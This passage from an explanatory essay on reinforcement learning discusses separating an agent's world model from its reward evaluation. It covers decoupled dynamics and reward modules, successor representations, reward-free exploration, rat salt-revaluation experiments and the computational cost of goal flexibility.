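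Convergence also seems more likely for some concepts than others. Temperature helps predict many things, so a good model of a house will probably represent it. The essay concedes that "human values" may be too incoherent to correspond to anything definite, and suggests simpler targets, such as carrying out instructions as the speaker meant them.

Even if the world model contains the right concept, somebody has to connect the evaluator to it. A very good model of the vault would represent both where the diamond is and where the guards believe it is, because their beliefs help to predict what they do. People recognise both concepts, and the two have the same value in every scene that the guards judge correctly.

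## Changing goals without relearning the world, and what that costs

Once an evaluator refers to the right things in the world model, the robot's owner can change what it rewards without changing the predictions. The cup robot switched paths as soon as its owner raised the penalty for time. A robot that had learned only the rule "take the long path" would have needed more trips to learn that the rule no longer suited its owner.

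An agent can change goals without relearning the world only if its world model is accurate about the situations the new goal leads to, and if it has enough time and computation to work out a new plan.

### Two modules trained apart

*Decoupling Dynamics and Reward for Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Satija and Pineau, 2018) describes an agent with two modules. The dynamics module learns from recorded actions, without rewards. Its encoder turns an observation into a latent state, and its decoder turns the latent state back into an observation. A forward model predicts the next latent state, and an inverse model predicts which action came between two successive latent states. The reward module contains a policy and a value function, both of which take the latent state as input.

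The researchers first trained the dynamics module on 100,000 samples of random movement by simulated bodies. They then froze the encoder and trained the reward module on new experience. To test transfer, they reversed the reward so that a swimmer and a four-legged "ant" had to move backwards, made the bodies denser and their joints stiffer, or did both. They kept the encoder in every case and compared the results with those of A3C, which learns a policy and a value function without a dynamics module.

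| Test | Two modules | A3C, fine-tuned | A3C, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, reversed reward (lower is better) | −86.3 | 0.6 | −4.6 |
| Ant, reversed reward (lower is better) | −908 | −11.8 | 2.2 |
| Swimmer, changed body (higher is better) | 66.9 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Ant, changed body (higher is better) | 793 | 50 | 35.2 |
| Swimmer, both changes (lower is better) | −65 | −5.1 | −4.9 |
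| Ant, both changes (lower is better) | −366 | −50.8 | −3.5 |

The gaps are large, but A3C had hardly learned to control the ant even on the original task, where it scored 24, against 508 for the agent with two modules. Much of the advantage may therefore come from a better latent state rather than from keeping the reward out of it. The reversed reward is also an odd goal. The original reward penalizes large movements and collisions, so the reversed one rewards them as well as moving backwards.

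The agent also didn't switch to the new goal immediately, because its reward module stores a policy and values, not a reward function. Zhang and colleagues had to retrain that module for every new reward. In a maze test, however, the agent used its frozen forward model to plan three steps ahead while it learned to reach a new goal. It learned much faster than A3C, even when the goal was in a different room from the goals in the dynamics module's training data.

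Training both modules at the same time, through a shared encoder, mostly undid the benefit. The ant's score on the original task fell from 508 to 54 and the half-cheetah's from 869 to 241, though a one-legged hopper did equally well either way. While the shared encoder is still learning, the reward module's inputs keep changing, and the policy determines which data the dynamics module sees. If reward gradients also shape the encoder, as in DreamerV3, the latent state may leave out details that only a later goal would need, so separate modules can still both depend on the original goal.

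### Storing visits instead of values

An agent can also separate rewards from knowledge without planning at all. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced the successor representation, which stores how often the agent expects to visit each state, with later visits discounted:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σ γᵗ × (1 if sₜ = s′, otherwise 0) ]

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

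The first sum runs over time steps and the second over states. The agent can learn M from experience in much the same way it would learn a value function.

Suppose a museum robot patrols a gallery, a hall and a workshop, and γ is 0.9. Starting from the gallery, its expected discounted visits to the three rooms are 4, 3 and 3. (They always add up to 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here.) If the rewards for being in the rooms are 1, 0 and 2, the patrol is worth

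4 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 3 × 2 = 10

Then the museum moves its best painting to the hall, and the rewards become 0, 2 and 0. The patrol is now worth 3 × 2 = 6. The robot needed no new experience or search to work this out.

However, 6 is only the value of the old patrol under the new rewards. If the robot went straight to the hall and stayed there, it would make 1 discounted visit to the gallery and 9 to the hall, for a value of 18. The stored counts can't be used to find this better route, because they cover only where the robot goes on the old patrol. Closing a door could also change nearly all of the counts, while a world model would need a correction only for that door.

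Later researchers reduced the first problem by storing counts for several policies. *A Case for Representation-Based SF in RL* traces this to work by André Barreto and others on successor features, which count features of states instead of states. Under a new reward, the agent evaluates each action with every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value. If the stored counts are exact, the agent does at least as well as it would by following the best stored policy. A museum robot that had also stored the counts for staying in the hall would get its 18. However, the agent is not guaranteed to find the best policy for a goal unlike any it has practised.

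### Exploring before there is a goal

A planner with a full world model could find the route to the hall if the model has learned about the hall. But an agent that has only pursued one goal may have little data about other places. In 2020, Chi Jin and colleagues worked out how much exploration would be enough for any goal. In their setting, called reward-free exploration, an agent first collects data without rewards. It then receives a reward function and must plan using only that data.

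Their method treats each state in turn as a temporary goal. The agent learns a policy for reaching that state, then uses all of these policies to collect data. It can neglect states that are nearly impossible to reach, since they can't contribute much to any plan. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, H the length of an episode, and ε the acceptable shortfall from the best possible return. The number of episodes needed grows roughly as

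S² × A × (a power of H) / ε²

After that, the agent can, with high probability, find a policy within ε of the best for any number of reward functions. Jin and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the factor S² in the worst case.

If the agent knows its one reward function from the start, the amount of data it needs grows only with the number of states, S. In a world with 100 states, preparing for every goal can therefore take on the order of 100 times as much data as preparing for one, because the agent needs the probability of each state that might follow an action rather than only the average value of what follows. By this very rough count, general exploration starts to save data after about as many unrelated goals as there are states.

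The theorem assumes a finite list of states that the agent can observe directly. A robot's camera can produce far too many different images for the bound to be useful, so the robot has to rely on a network to generalise from the scenes it has seen, and the theorem doesn't cover how well the network does this.

### A cue for salt

Animals change some of their goals whenever they become hungry or thirsty. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats can do this for a need they have never had. Whenever one metal lever appeared, the rats received a squirt of very salty water, about as concentrated as the Dead Sea. A second lever was followed by sugar water, and a third by nothing. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

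The researchers then gave the rats injections that imitate the brain's signals of severe salt deficiency. The next day the salt lever appeared again, without any salt. The rats approached it the first time they saw it, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Such salty water had disgusted them every time they had tasted it. Their behaviour toward the other two levers didn't change. Several days later, when their salt balance was restored, the salt lever became less attractive to them again.

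If the rats had stored only a single value for each lever, the salt lever's value would have stayed negative until they tasted salt in the new state. They must have remembered something about what the lever predicted besides how unpleasant the salt had been. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, interpret this as a kind of model-based evaluation, in which the brain predicts saltiness and the brain's current state determines the value of saltiness. They add that an ordinary search through remembered outcomes would not have been enough, because the rats remembered salt only as unpleasant.

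A world model isn't the only explanation. In Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, the brain learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights these values by its current needs:

V(s) = Σ mᵢ Vᵢ(s)

Suppose the salt lever has a stored salt value of 1, and the weight for salt is −1 in a healthy rat and +1 in a deficient one. When the rat becomes deficient, the lever's total value changes from −1 to +1 at once, without the rat having to predict that a squirt of salt water comes next. Millidge and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a simulation. Their method also needs much less memory than the successor representation. For a grid of 36 squares with three kinds of reward, it stores 108 values, while a full table of visits has 1,296 entries. But the agent can switch only among kinds of reward it already tracks. Millidge and colleagues assume that rats are hardwired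 to track salt because it matters for survival.

Both explanations separate evaluation from at least part of what the animal has learned. The experiment can't distinguish between them, and it doesn't show that rats can plan for a new goal. The lever wasn't salty, and pressing it had never produced salt. When rats in earlier experiments had to choose an action to get salt, they often failed until they had tasted it while deficient, though Robinson and Berridge also cite cases in which deficient rats pressed a lever paired with salt.

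Rapid revaluation also occurs with ordinary food. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) measured dopamine in rats that had learned that a cue predicted food. After the rats had eaten their fill, the cue triggered less dopamine release, even though it had not been paired with the food again. They conclude that model-based and model-free mechanisms both contribute.

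### The price of being able to switch

Beren Millidge, who also worked on the reward-bases model, argues against full separation in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, the claim that an agent of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. In a revised version, Millidge distinguishes two meanings of the thesis. He disputes the assumption that a finished agent will be able to switch between arbitrary goals while it runs, but not that designers may be able to build an agent for any goal they choose.

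The first drawback is the computation that search requires. In Zhang and colleagues' maze, the agent has four possible moves, so checking every sequence of up to three moves takes 4 + 16 + 64 = 84 predictions, and checking up to ten moves would take about 1.4 million. A learned policy takes one pass through a network per move, however far away the goal is. A selective search would examine far fewer sequences, but it needs a policy or value function to guide it, and both depend on the goal.

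A general model also has to use some of its weights to keep information that might matter for some possible goal, even if nobody ever sets that goal. A value-equivalent model can use those weights for its one task. An agent that must be ready for every goal also can't take many of the shortcuts that work for a particular one. For example, a courier who always delivers to the same address can memorise the turns without learning the rest of the city.

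Whether flexibility is worth the extra computing depends on how often the goal changes. Suppose a general world model takes 100 hours of computing to train and 5 more for each new goal, while a specialised agent takes 30 hours for each goal. The totals are equal at four goals, and after that the general model uses less. If the general agent also searches before it acts, using 2 extra hours of computing a day, and each goal lasts ten days, the search uses 20 of the 25 hours saved per goal. The totals are then equal only at 20 goals. If each goal lasts 12.5 days or more, the general agent always uses more computing in total.

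Millidge concludes that fully separate parts are one end of a trade-off, and that both people and powerful AI systems fall somewhere in the middle. He leaves open the most important question, which is how steep the trade-off is for very capable systems. It may be less steep than he suggests. One reader replied that large pretrained models can already pursue any goal a person might plausibly have, because their training data contains people pursuing so many. Such a model can switch goals when it gets a new instruction, even though nobody gave it a separate evaluator. It can probably switch only to goals that its training data covers.

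### Whether general models now repay their cost

Researchers developing recent general world models hope that one expensive round of training will serve many later tasks. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) argues that a machine with a good enough general world model could act in unfamiliar environments without further training, as people do when they extrapolate from experience. Experiments so far support a more modest version of this claim.

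Several recent designs avoid the computation that search requires by using the world model only to train a policy. *PWM*, a method for controlling many kinds of simulated bodies, trains one world model on recorded data from many tasks and extracts policies from it. Barker and Leonetti's agent also learned each of its goals inside a frozen world model. Learning a goal this way takes time but no new experience of the world, and the trained policy then needs as little computation to act as a specialised agent. Barker and Leonetti's world of coloured objects was very small, though, so random steps were enough to cover what every goal required.

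Predictive training can help even when the goal never changes. In text games, it improved WM-PPO's specialised policy, which counts against part of Millidge's argument. But WM-PPO's finished agent runs without the world model, so it can't use that model to plan for a new goal, which supports another part of the argument.

For real robots, the initial training takes much more computing and data, as V-JEPA 2's million hours of video suggest. Researchers can't tell whether that was worthwhile from success on a new task. They would have to add up the computing and data used for the original training and for a long series of goals, then compare the total with what it would take to train a specialist for each goal.

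An agent with a world model may also not adapt quickly when the world changes but the goal stays the same. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (Balloch, 2024) compared DreamerV2 with PPO, a common method without a world model, and with WorldCloner, whose world model is made of readable rules. When a different key began to open a door, DreamerV2 adapted first, then WorldCloner, then PPO. When deadly lava became safe to cross, WorldCloner found the new shortcut faster than PPO, and DreamerV2 never found it. DreamerV2's model probably still undervalued crossing the lava, so its policy never tried it.
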